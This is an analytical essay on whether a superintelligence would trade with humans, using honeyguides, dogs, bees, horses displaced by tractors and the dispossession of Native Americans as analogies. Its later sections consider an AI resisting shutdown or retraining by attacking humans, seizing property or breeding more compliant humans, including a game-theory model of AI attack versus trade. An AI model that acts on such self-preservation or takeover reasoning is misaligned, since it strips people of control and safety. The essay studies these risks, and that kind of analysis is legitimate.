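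Eswatini is a counterexample. It is Africa's third-largest producer of cane sugar, but honey-hunting with honeyguides is still common among boys who herd cattle, mostly as recreation. Only 12 of 79 hunters relied significantly on selling honey. When Nhlabatsi and colleagues asked whether the practice had changed, 35 of 77 said it had, but only two of them mentioned beekeeping. The researchers found the hunters mainly through a radio advertisement, so we can't tell from the interviews how many people have lost interest. Even so, the interviews show that people may keep working with an animal they no longer need if they enjoy it.

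### Lassie's wages

A reader of Grace's post objected that people can already communicate with many animals, some of which understand payment and exchange, yet people own these animals instead of trading with them. The reader gave the example of Lassie, who gets a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears however many millions she earns for her trainer, and added that if she doesn't behave, people breed a dog that does.

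Suppose a sheepdog saves a farmer $10,000 a year in wages and costs $1,000 a year to keep. A person doing the same work could threaten to leave and might get most of the $10,000. A dog can't bargain like this, so the farmer pays only for its keep and is left with $9,000. Teaching the dog more commands would make it more valuable to the farmer without raising the cost of its keep.

Grace's defenders reasonably replied that better communication would make new trades possible. One dog owner would happily give many treats to stop a dog eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive vet visits, but couldn't explain the deal to the dog. However, another participant pointed out that New Zealanders already train dogs to stay away from kiwis, using something unpleasant instead of a treat. Better communication would also help owners make threats.

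Many dogs get much more than their work requires. Owners pay for animal psychiatrists, and companies are trying to make pets live longer. But owners spend this money because they love their dogs, and they may spend just as much on a dog that does no work. Dogs without owners often do much worse. Participants in the discussion described people in some countries shooting strays or throwing stones at them, though they disagreed about how typical this was.

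Wolves, from which people bred dogs, may once have had an arrangement with people more like the honeyguide's. Van der Wal and colleagues report that many Indigenous accounts from North America describe people and wolves hunting bison together. On one hypothesis, the wolves tracked and chased the prey, and people killed it with spears and left the wolves a share of the meat. The scientific literature lacks detailed first-hand accounts, so the evidence is weaker than for honeyguides. The partnership ended in the 19th century, when European settlers killed the wolves and their prey and killed or drove out the people who hunted with them.

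### Do beekeepers trade with bees?

Another reader thought that "we don't trade with bees" sounds much less true than "we don't trade with ants". Bees provide honey and pollinate crops, and in return they get a home and some care.

A critic answered that honeybees are worse off than dogs. Beekeepers breed them selectively, sometimes by artificial insemination. They keep the bees in frames, truck them around and calm them with smoke or carbon dioxide. At the end of summer they take the honey and leave cheap corn syrup. They kill sick or uncooperative queens and limit colony size to prevent swarming.

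Beekeepers work hard to prevent swarming, and this matters most to whether beekeeping is a trade between people and bees. When a colony swarms, many of the bees fly off with a queen to nest somewhere else, which is the closest thing bees have to quitting.

Beekeepers can also make a good case for what they do. People would raid bees' nests for honey even if nobody kept hives, and taking honey from a hive harms the bees less. All 15 beekeepers interviewed in Eswatini said they took only the combs with honey in them and left those with young bees. Among honey-hunters there, 73% said they left some of the young behind. Smoke saves bees by reducing stinging, since a honeybee usually dies after stinging a person. Killing a diseased colony can protect others nearby. Beekeepers also treat bees for parasites and feed them when food is short.

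Even so, the critic quoted the bee researcher Thomas Seeley as saying that nobody disputes that free-living bees have a better and easier life. People disagree about whether keeping bees that way is economically realistic. Beekeepers clearly gain from the arrangement. A colony is somewhat better off than if it were robbed in a tree, but probably worse off than if it were left alone. Honeybees have also declined in the United States, where people keep them commercially. The country had 6 million colonies in 1947 and has lost 3.5 million since, according to a report quoted in the same discussion.

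Some beekeeping is less controlling. In Adamaoua, beekeepers hang hives made of grass and other plant material in trees and wait for wild swarms to move in. Gruber reports that they harvest the honey after a few months but otherwise leave the bees alone. These bees choose the hive and can abandon it, so they in effect exchange honey for shelter, although they don't know this when they move in.

### Chimpanzees and the cost of keeping

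Chimpanzees should be much better trading partners than bees. Researchers have taught chimpanzees to swap tokens for food, so they understand at least a simple exchange. The reader who brought up Lassie argued that people still don't hire them, because no service a chimpanzee could sell is worth more than $20,000 a year plus the cost of dealing with an animal that might maul someone at any moment.

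The reader gave no source for the $20,000, but is right that a dangerous worker costs more to keep, because the opportunity cost includes cages, guards and expected damage. If a chimpanzee had even a 1% chance each year of causing $2 million of harm, the expected damage would add another $20,000 a year. The chimpanzee could be honest, understand its wages and do useful work every day, and still cost more than it was worth.

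Humans could have the same problem with a superintelligence. A small chance that a worker will sabotage something valuable may outweigh everything the worker produces. Being dangerous can help in a negotiation, because the other side might make concessions to avoid a fight. But it didn't help chimpanzees used in research, because people could lock them up.

### Why nobody owns honeyguides

Dogs understand people far better than honeyguides do. A dog can learn dozens of commands and follow a pointing finger, while a honeyguide responds to a call or two. But the honeyguide has the better deal because, unlike the dog, it can turn people down, so better communication doesn't necessarily lead to trade.

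The bird can ignore people's calls because it can live without them. It mainly eats insects, and wax is a supplement, so it loses little when nobody follows it. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the species is widespread and that conservationists class it as "Least Concern", even though people in many places have stopped following it. A sheepdog depends more on people and may lose its home if nobody wants it.

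Honeyguides would also be hard to breed. They lay their eggs in other species' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks, so a breeder would need to keep the hosts too. A caged honeyguide also couldn't lead people to bees' nests, because the birds learn where nests are by flying around and inspecting them.

None of this stops people from replacing the honeyguide. They don't need a better guide to do so if they can keep bees in hives. But it does protect the bird from becoming property while people still use it to find honey.

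The reader who brought up Lassie gave a grimmer example of what can happen to uncooperative animals. People in the ancient Near East found the Syrian wild ass hard to manage and switched to horses, and humans eventually drove the ass to extinction. The switch is only weakly linked to the extinction, though, since the last Syrian wild asses died in the 1920s, about four thousand years after horses became common there. Being useless to people didn't cause the extinction, but it left few people with a reason to prevent it.

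### What a superintelligence might breed

Humans would understand a superintelligence's offers far better than a dog understands its owner's. They could ask for more, complain about the terms and point out when the AI broke a promise. But even if a dog could state its demands, its owner would have no need to meet them. If humans couldn't leave, or couldn't survive without the AI, a common language might mostly make it easier for the AI to give them orders.

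Breeding makes this worse for the weaker party. One participant objected that Lassie would earn a lot of money if people could talk to her properly and she had a wolf's desires instead of a dog's eagerness to please. The reader who had first mentioned Lassie replied that removing those desires was the whole point of breeding wolves into dogs. By choosing which animals had young, people changed what the animals wanted and produced workers that rarely try to leave and are happy with a small reward such as a biscuit.

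This matters for the replacement condition because the less demanding substitute can be a descendant of the original worker instead of a machine. A superintelligence that found humans useful but demanding could therefore change their descendants' demands while keeping the traits that made humans useful.

People took thousands of years to breed wolves into modern dogs, and human generations are much longer than wolves'. An AI might edit genes instead, or use a method that doesn't involve biology. Another of Grace's readers argued that persuasion would be enough. People already talk each other into giving money to charity or fighting in wars, so something much cleverer could get what it wanted from humans by convincing them it was right, without paying them. This is plausible for some people and some requests, but the reader offered no evidence that it would work on nearly everyone.

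Redesigning humans would also make sense only if no machine could do the work for less than the cost of feeding even a very obedient human. So humans are most likely to be redesigned, as dogs were, if their work is still valuable but they have lost the power to refuse.

Grace's readers disagreed about how bad it would be for an AI to keep humans like dogs. One thought it would still be a win compared with the other things an AI indifferent to people might do. Another, in a separate discussion, considered it the best realistic outcome but saw that as a reason to stop building such systems. He wrote that "maybe someone will occasionally throw a stick for us to chase," but humans would make none of the important decisions about their future and might be sterilised or put down.

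## Horses: useful until engines replaced them

Horses are probably the best-known example of workers that people stopped needing. They followed instructions and worked reliably, and nobody had to bargain with them because people owned them. In the twentieth century, engines began to do the same work with fewer resources. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by almost nine-tenths in about forty years.

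### Why railways needed more horses

For nearly 6,000 years, better technology mostly increased demand for horses. In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, an interview about his working paper, the historian Matthew Lowenstein says people first used horses mainly for war, while oxen did most of the ploughing. Horses became farmers' main draft animals between about 1000 AD and the Industrial Revolution.

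Steam trains replaced horses on some routes but increased the demand for them overall, although some people had predicted that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses obsolete. According to *Learning more from horse employment history*, a forum post about what horses can teach us about jobs, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station, and traffic grew so much that the extra short journeys needed more horses than the trains had replaced. The number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

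Canals had worked in a similar way. A horse can tow about 50 times as much weight in a barge as it can pull in a cart. Some observers expected canals to put most transport horses out of work, but people moved far more goods, and total demand for horses held steady or grew. *The Decline and Fall of the Horse*, a related conference paper, adds that technological progress also made horses cheaper to feed and house.

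According to the economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026), the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and more than six times as many, 27.3 million, in 1920. By then, people had been wrongly predicting for about a century that machines would replace horses, but the prediction soon came true. Lowenstein thinks they understood what technology could eventually do but underestimated how hard it would be. Rising demand showed that the machines of the day still left work for horses, but not how long that would last.

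### From 26.7 million to 3 million

Lowenstein's interviewer says the graph in his paper shows the American population of horses, ponies and donkeys peaking above 25 million in 1920 and levelling off at around 3 million by 1970. Official statistics are similar. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) used records from the US Department of Agriculture and the Census Bureau to study how tractors spread. Farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960.

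Horses disappeared from cities much faster. The number kept off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to an estimated 2.13 million in 1920, and then to 380,000 in 1925.

On farms, demand for the kind of work horses did was growing quickly. Olmstead and Rhode estimated how much pulling power American farms had, in millions of horsepower:

| Year | Animals | Tractors | Tractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
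| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

Total power almost quadrupled over these forty years, while the area of harvested cropland stayed roughly constant. Horses supplied none of the added power. More demand for a kind of work helps a worker only if no other worker or machine can do the extra work more cheaply.

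Tractors replaced horses one task at a time. Early ones were good at ploughing but too big and clumsy to weed between rows of growing corn. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do that and also drive harvesting equipment directly from its engine. Rubber tyres, introduced on tractors in 1932, made them useful for hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses for anything.

It was once easy to believe that there would always be some jobs left for horses. International Harvester, which made tractors, assured farmers in a 1915 sales booklet that they would always have to keep some horses for "the light jobs". Even in 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had only a tractor. By 1954, 38% had only a tractor.

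### Three acres for a horse

A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Between 1880 and 1920, draft animals on farms ate the output of about 22% of the cropland Americans harvested, and those in cities and mines ate another 5%. The total cropland used to feed these animals peaked at 93 million acres in 1915. Farm horses and mules also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture, roughly another three acres each.

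Once tractors could do the work, farmers could use this land for something else. By 1960, only 5 million acres of cropland still fed horses and mules. Farmers used much of the rest to grow food and fibre for people, and most of the pasture went to cattle.

Lowenstein bases his warning about AI on this. Keeping something that is no longer useful, and that nobody values enough for its own sake, has a very high opportunity cost. He argues that an AI with its own goals would have an equally strong incentive to take the resources humans need, even without any hostility towards them.

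The history of horses suggests that there can be an incentive to replace workers even when they are cheap to keep. Horses became cheaper to feed because the land that tractors released helped push crop prices down. By 1930, hay had fallen to half its 1910 price. Horses still lost their jobs because their work was worth even less than this lower cost. A superintelligence with plenty of land and energy might need only a small share of them to keep humans, and still gain by replacing them.

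The price of tractors was falling too. Henry Ford cut the price of his Fordson tractor from $625 to $395 in 1922, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. Yet most studies that compared tractors with horses found only a small difference in cost. Olmstead and Rhode explain that the price of horses was falling to match. After inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915.

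A farmer who already owned horses could therefore sensibly keep them for years, while a breeder had less and less reason to raise new ones. The small gap in cost was a stage in the horse's decline, though a farmer could easily have mistaken it for a sign that horses would remain competitive. A similar cost gap between human workers and AI would be poor evidence of job security if it stayed small only because wages kept falling.

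Horses also needed food and care when there was no work for them. Ploughing took about 60% of the power needed over a year to grow wheat, and White notes that farmers often had to keep one or two extra horses for it. The Department of Agriculture's estimates imply that around 1920 each farm horse or mule took nearly 60 hours of someone's time a year, regardless of the price of hay.

### A job that doesn't pay for the hay

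People have long used horses to question economists' optimism about work. In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that technology might do to workers what it had done to horses. A commenter on Econlib asked in 2010 why most horses hadn't benefited from comparative advantage, and Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) raised much the same question. Most economists reject Leontief's comparison, partly because the mass unemployment he feared hasn't happened.

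*Learning more from horse employment history* answers the question with an example. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles for every acre it ploughs, and the horse gives up only 5. So the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

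Suppose a farmer has a horse, a tractor and three acres to plough. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul an extra 10 ton-miles. The farmer should keep the horse only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than the horse costs to keep.

Some invented prices show how a horse could stop being worth keeping even as feed became cheaper. Suppose a horse earns the farmer $1 a day by hauling, and costs 40 cents to feed and another 40 cents to shelter and care for. It is worth keeping. Now suppose that trucks and better tractors halve what hauling earns, and that the price of feed also halves. The horse now earns 50 cents a day and costs 60. The farmer is better off without it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

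One reader of the post was puzzled that horses could stop being worth their upkeep while tractors were making their feed cheaper. The author suggested that shelter, vets and the farmer's time had not become cheaper as well. The hours that farmers spent on horses fit this explanation. The author also recognized that the explanation weakens the comparison with humans, because advanced AI might make nearly everything people need cheaper, including housing and medical care.

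As with Freedonia's hotdog machine, the tractor also limits what the horse can earn. A tractor ploughs an acre, which takes a horse a day, in a fifth of a day. A farmer who can hire tractors freely will therefore never pay more for a horse for a day than for a tractor for a fifth of a day.

Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* applies the same test to the common reassurance that when machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and the industries that make those things hire the displaced workers. It asks why this wouldn't also apply to the oats, apples and grooming that horses live on. The argument can't hold for every kind of worker, because it didn't hold for horses.

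### Would it have helped horses to be free?

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives a different explanation. Ricardo's theory assumes that each side is free to refuse a trade, and horses were never free to refuse.

This is a good reason not to call the horse's work trade. It doesn't explain the collapse, though, because free horses would have had the same problem. They could have bargained while they were useful, but by 1940 a free horse without land would have had to buy hay with wages that no longer covered its cost. A horse that owned a few acres could have lived on them without working for anybody, much as honeyguides live on insects when nobody follows them.

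Readers of the post disagreed about how far its argument applies to AI. One said that a superintelligence might have such valuable things to do that it would gain by leaving some work to humans, even if they did it badly, and that nobody had proved otherwise. Another replied with the example of a toddler who offers to cook dinner using $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's time is free, but the need for supervision and the risk to the ingredients could make accepting the offer a net loss.

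The second reader, who gave no figures, still thought a superintelligence would probably gain by hiring humans for some tasks. But he doubted the pay would be enough to live on, except perhaps in an early transitional period, and found it very implausible that there would be enough such work for everyone in the long run.

### Ways in which humans are not horses

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why humans are unlikely to share the horse's fate.

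His first reason is that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, beating them by about the same margin at everything, while AI is not a perfect substitute for humans. If it were, an AI that could replace ten software engineers could also replace ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Since AI's lead varies from task to task, humans and AI can specialise, and humans can produce more than they would without AI.

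The history of tractors doesn't fit this very well. For decades tractors were much better than horses at ploughing and worse at other jobs, which is why many farms kept both. Tractors became close substitutes for horses only after engineers had spent years fixing those weaknesses. AI's abilities are also uneven, but the history of the horse gives little reason to expect them to stay uneven. Tabarrok himself accepts that producing more doesn't guarantee higher wages, because the price of what people produce may fall faster than their output rises.

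Tabarrok's second reason is that humans can use new technology and horses can't. Farmers still make money although food has become much cheaper, because machines such as tractors let each of them produce much more. The difference is real, but Tabarrok exaggerates it. The canal barge let a horse move 50 times as much, and horses were pulling combine harvesters by the 1880s. People invested in this equipment while it was profitable, then designed new equipment for tractors. Humans can choose their own tools, but they also depend on investment, and the owners of capital may prefer machines that need no human operator.

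The third reason is that humans own the AI systems and will spend much of the income on things other humans make. When machines made farming and transport cheaper, people spent most of the savings on goods and services that horses couldn't provide. Humans are more versatile than horses, and many customers may prefer to deal with a person.

Albrecht's central argument is that as goods became cheaper, Americans moved their spending towards services, where a larger share of income goes to workers. He supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy, that the remaining 15% of spending goes to things like elder care and live performance, and that at least 30% of that remainder pays for human labour. Workers would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of all spending. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends entirely on two percentages that he chose for the example.

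He has better evidence that people value human work for its own sake. In one set of experiments, keeping other people from buying the same artwork raised its value by 44% if a human had made it and by 21% if an AI had. Horses still have a few jobs of this kind, such as racing and pony rides, because the customers want a horse.

### If an AI takes the property

Tabarrok also describes two ways his argument could fail. In one, AI stops getting much cleverer while robots improve quickly, so machines replace many workers without making the world much richer. In the other, people spend most of their income on virtual goods that only AI can make. Humans still own the AI in both cases.

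If an AI could take whatever it wanted, most of the differences between humans and horses would matter much less. Humans would no longer own the AI or receive income from it. They might still want to hire each other, but they would have little to pay with, and the AI might have no interest in handmade furniture or live music. They would also lose the freedom to choose their work if the AI could punish them for refusing, although people can work badly on purpose in ways hard to detect.

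People would keep their ability to learn new tasks, since nobody can confiscate it. But it would help them only where they could do a new task more cheaply than a machine, and the AI would be learning too. Knowing how to use advanced tools would be worth little to people without access to them.

Humans can also see the problem coming, an advantage over horses that doesn't depend on owning anything. Horses had no influence over whether anyone built tractors. The Horse Association of America campaigned against tractors, blaming them for the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, but farmers kept buying them. Lowenstein wants people to consider dramatically slowing or halting work on the most advanced AI, which they can do only while they still control it.

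### What affection did for horses

A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objected that people hadn't sent the horses to glue factories. This is mostly right for the early decades. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor. In 1940, farms lost 314,000 horses and mules, and slaughterhouses under federal inspection killed 19,000 of them, or 6%. The share rose later but never reached half.

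The population probably shrank mainly because people bred fewer horses. Breeders had already cut back sharply when prices fell in the mid-1890s, and they could easily do so again. In 1920 the country had over 8 million geldings and only 129,000 stallions.

People still like horses. An official survey counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in the United States in 1999, almost all of them kept for recreation. Farms alone had about five times as many in 1918. As Lowenstein says, people valued horses, but not enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to feed them.

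People's affection for horses therefore helped those already alive much more than it helped maintain their numbers. A superintelligence equally fond of humans might let everyone alive grow old in comfort but want far fewer people after that.

The commenter also suggested that people enjoy riding today because horses were once so useful. If so, people had thousands of years to grow fond of horses before engines replaced them, but an AI might need humans for only a few years.

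## European settlers and Native Americans: trade and dispossession

Unlike ants or horses, Native Americans could understand an offer and refuse it. For more than two centuries they sold Europeans goods that were badly wanted, but they still lost almost all of their land.

Europeans had more guns, settlers kept arriving, and epidemics of European diseases killed a large part of the Native population. These differences, not intelligence, separated the two sides, so the case can't show how a more intelligent species would treat a less intelligent one. But Grace's explanation for why humans don't trade with ants, that the two can't communicate, doesn't apply here, because settlers and Native Americans could talk to each other. That leaves the question she saw behind the ant argument, which is why anyone would negotiate when they could steal.

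### Furs, deerskins and shell money

European hatters wanted beaver fur because it made good felt. Native hunters trapped beavers and sold the pelts to French, Dutch and English traders for metal tools, cloth and guns. In the Southeast they mainly sold deerskins. In New England both colonists and Native people used wampum, beads that coastal peoples made from shells, and Massachusetts at times treated it as legal currency.

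The fur trade met all four of the conditions that Grace's reader set for trading with ants. Interpreters made communication easy. Traders gave hunters goods on credit against next season's furs, which they would not have done if hunters rarely repaid them. The hunters did useful work reliably, and for a long time Europeans had no cheaper way to get beaver.

Trade also went on along the overland trails to Oregon and California, though many people picture the wagon trains under constant attack. Christianity Today's *Don’t Circle the Wagons* (2007), a review of a book by the historian Michael Tate, says he presents considerable evidence that emigrants and Native people both saw enormous potential gains from trading repeatedly.

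The United States also bought land. By the 20th century it had paid tribes about $800 million, which averages about 42 cents an acre over the 1.9 billion acres of the 48 contiguous states. From 1820, the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre. The comparison is rough, because the government paid tribes at very different times and paid nothing for some of the land.

In a forum discussion about whether comparative advantage would protect people from AI, one participant wrote that Europeans hadn't traded much with Native Americans. A reader called this wildly mistaken and pointed to furs, deerskins, wampum and land sales. The participant replied that the trade was still very minor compared with the theft.

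The figures on land loss support the reply. In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America* (Science, 2021), Farrell, Burow and colleagues compared the land that tribes in today's United States once held with what they hold now, and estimated a loss of almost 99%. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land left, and the others have on average 2.6% of their former area. Carlos, Feir and Redish argue in a working paper that economic historians misunderstand some of the main themes of American economic history because they discuss this dispossession so little.

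### Why the fur trade didn't protect the hunters

Fur traders needed Native hunters to stay where they lived, but farmers who wanted to plough the same land needed them to leave. The trade lasted longest in places such as northern Canada, where hardly anyone wanted to farm.

Suppose a valley's furs earn a colony £100 a year after it pays the hunters, and the same valley would earn £300 a year as farmland. Although the fur trade is profitable, a colony that cares only about money would prefer the farms, as long as removing the hunters costs less than the extra £200 a year is worth.

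Yudkowsky writes that Ricardo's law doesn't imply that Europeans would get richest by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because Native Americans' labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". This is a modest claim, and the history supports it. The size of the trade refutes the cruder claim that the strong don't bother to trade with the weak. But even large, long-lasting trade is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, because a partner can be worth trading with for two hundred years and still hold land worth more than the trade.

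Trade could even help the United States take Native American land. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts. He had noticed that when they couldn't pay their debts, they became willing to "lop them off by a cession of lands".

Yudkowsky's example compares taking the land with leaving it alone. Settlers could also buy it at a price the owners would freely accept, but they often didn't, which needs a separate explanation.

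### Buying land or fighting for it

In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) proposed that each side in a land dispute compares what it could get by bargaining with what it expects from fighting, after subtracting what it would spend or lose on each. According to *The American Conservative*, their model predicts that violence becomes more likely when fighting gets easier, perhaps because one side has better weapons. It also predicts that a deal becomes more likely when negotiating gets easier, perhaps because other tribes clearly recognise a tribe's right to its land.

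As a made-up example, suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 60 to the tribe living on it, and whoever wins a war keeps it.

| | Even match | Settlers stronger | Settlers stronger, others pay for the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers' chance of winning | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Cost of war to the settlers | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Cost of war to the tribe | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| What the settlers expect from war | 30 | 70 | 90 |
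| Most the settlers would pay for the land | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Least the tribe would take rather than fight | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In all three cases, both sides would do better with a sale at some price than with a war, so being stronger mainly lets the settlers pay less. In the middle column, they will pay at most 30 for land that is worth 60 to the tribe. The tribe does better by selling than by fighting, but worse than if the settlers had gone away. This isn't trade, because the tribe can't refuse to sell and still keep its land. Many of the treaties by which the United States bought land were probably forced sales like this.

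War becomes likely once negotiating has a cost. Somebody has to find out who is entitled to sell, agree on boundaries and draw up a treaty. If this costs the settlers 15, they will still negotiate in the first two cases. In the third, buying instead of fighting would save them at most 10, so they fight.

The value of the land matters too. If the land in the middle column were worth only 20 to the settlers, they would expect to lose 2 by going to war, and the tribe could ignore their threats. A tribe on poor land may therefore be safe until somebody finds a use for the land. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty reserving the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874. The government tried to buy the hills, the Sioux refused, and in 1877, after a war, Congress took the hills.

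### Treaties and battles

Anderson and McChesney's main evidence is a comparison of treaties with battles. According to *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of their paper, tribes often gave way when settlers first arrived, and when they did press a claim, they usually reached a peaceful bargain. Treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change slightly later, with far more treaties than battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840 and more battles than treaties over the next three decades. Wood's *The elasticity of force* (1992) also describes a government that first got land mainly by purchase and later took it by force. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with tribes.

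The proposed explanation is the standing army, a permanent professional force. Before it existed, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. According to Reason, the army dates to the Mexican War of the 1840s, after which taxpayers elsewhere paid for much of the fighting, as in the last column of the table. A book review from the Independent Institute reports Anderson's stronger claim that Indian wars increased after the Civil War because a standing army needed someone to fight.

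Counting treaties is a poor way to measure peace, though. The expulsion of the Cherokees from the Southeast would count as one treaty and no battles. A small minority of the tribe signed a treaty giving up its land there in 1835. The army used that treaty to expel the rest in 1838, and thousands died.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that a standing army was enough to turn settlers from buying land to fighting for it. Windisch (2018) traces American acceptance of a standing army to the 1790s, when an alliance of tribes inflicted a disastrous defeat on American troops in the Ohio Country. If the idea were right, battles should have overtaken treaties much sooner than they did, although the delay may be because the early army was small. The sequence also suggests that causation can just as easily run the other way, from wars to armies.

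In the middle of the century, prospectors also found gold, companies built railways, and the frontier reached the mounted peoples of the Plains. Anderson himself expected horses to increase warfare there. The evidence fits the idea that people fight more when fighting burdens them less, but it can't show how much of the change came from the army.

*Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* applies the same reasoning to wars between tribes, and argues that it fits the evidence better than cultural explanations do.

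### Hume's powerless creatures

If the settlers in the table were certain to win and war cost them nothing, they would not pay for the land. A participant in the forum discussion said that if the weaker side has no leverage, the stronger side might offer it nothing better than a painless death in return for not fighting back.

The philosopher David Hume considered this extreme in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make people "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but no duty of justice toward them. The creatures would have no right to property, and would keep what they held only as long as people allowed it.

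Hume argued that rules of justice and property exist because they are useful to those who accept them. Someone who can take anything without consequences gains nothing by accepting such rules. This argument is better at explaining when the powerful are likely to respect rights than at showing what they ought to do. A reader can agree that only kindness would restrain people in Hume's example and still think robbing the creatures would be unjust.

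Hume thought animals were too weak to make people feel their resentment. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to "imagine" they were in the same position with Native Americans, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. But Native Americans were not that weak when he wrote this in 1751. Forty years later, a Native American alliance in the Ohio Country killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle. Native Americans could make their resentment felt for a long time, and while they could, governments had a practical reason to negotiate.

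Being useful would not have given Hume's creatures rights. He expected humans to have absolute command over them and the creatures to obey like servants, an arrangement much like slavery. Europeans and their descendants enslaved millions of Africans and many Native Americans. Owners depended on these people's skills and made fortunes from their work without trading with them.

An enslaved person's value gave the owner a reason to keep that person alive and just as strong a reason to prevent an escape. But on many Caribbean sugar plantations, owners worked people to death and bought new captives to replace them. Unlike Hume's creatures, enslaved people could fight back, and in Haiti they won their freedom by war.

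### Attack or trade between humans and AI

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider AI systems that have goals people don't share, can reason strategically and are very roughly as capable as humans.

Under today's law, such a system would be its developer's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. An AI that expects this has a reason to prevent it, and because governments would back the company, preventing it may require disempowering humans in general. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can either attack the other or ignore it.

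| | Humans ignore | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI ignores | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

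A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans could secure peace just by giving AIs a right not to be deleted. Humans would lose something whenever they respected this right, so AIs would expect them to abandon it eventually.

It might not work even if AIs believed in it. Humans would need to hand over more than 1,000 of what they gain by dominating the AI, since the AI can get 1,000 by fighting, and still keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. This is possible if domination is worth 5,000 to humans, but not if it is worth 3,999.

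Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Companies already have these rights. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked, and either side could go to court if the other didn't deliver. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of only 3, but after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

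They wouldn't give AIs every right that humans have. They think giving AIs the rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities would make humans less safe.

### Does the arithmetic work?

The figure of 1,667 depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned by trading. A real attacker would keep those earnings, so it would do better by trading only if at least 1,667 deals were still to come. An AI that expected to replace its human partners soon would have less reason not to attack, however long it had traded with them. Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round.

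They also leave out discounting, the tendency of people and perhaps AIs to value later gains less. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of deals worth 3 adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so trade never catches up with attack. For trade to catch up, the discount must be below 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06% per deal, which is about 20% a year with one deal a day.

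An AI that made thousands of deals a day could easily meet this condition. But the discount has to account for both impatience and the chance that trade will end for some other reason, such as the invention of a cheaper substitute.

Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side still does best to strike if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and it is one reason they want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous. Granting rights that humans could easily withhold would show that humans meant to cooperate.

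Another assumption is that all humans act as one player and all AIs as another. American settlers didn't act that way. Some profited from land that other people had paid an army to conquer. Salib and Goldstein mention a similar case, the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent. This damaged Portugal's commerce so badly that foreigners became reluctant to do business there, but the Inquisition kept the property. An AI might likewise attack to get something for itself even if AIs as a group would gain more from trade.

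### When one side can win at little cost

Salib and Goldstein intend their argument for AI rights to apply to AIs of moderate power. People can control weaker AIs without giving them rights. If an AI could easily defeat humanity and had nothing to gain from trade, they write, humanity would die whether or not it gave the AI rights.

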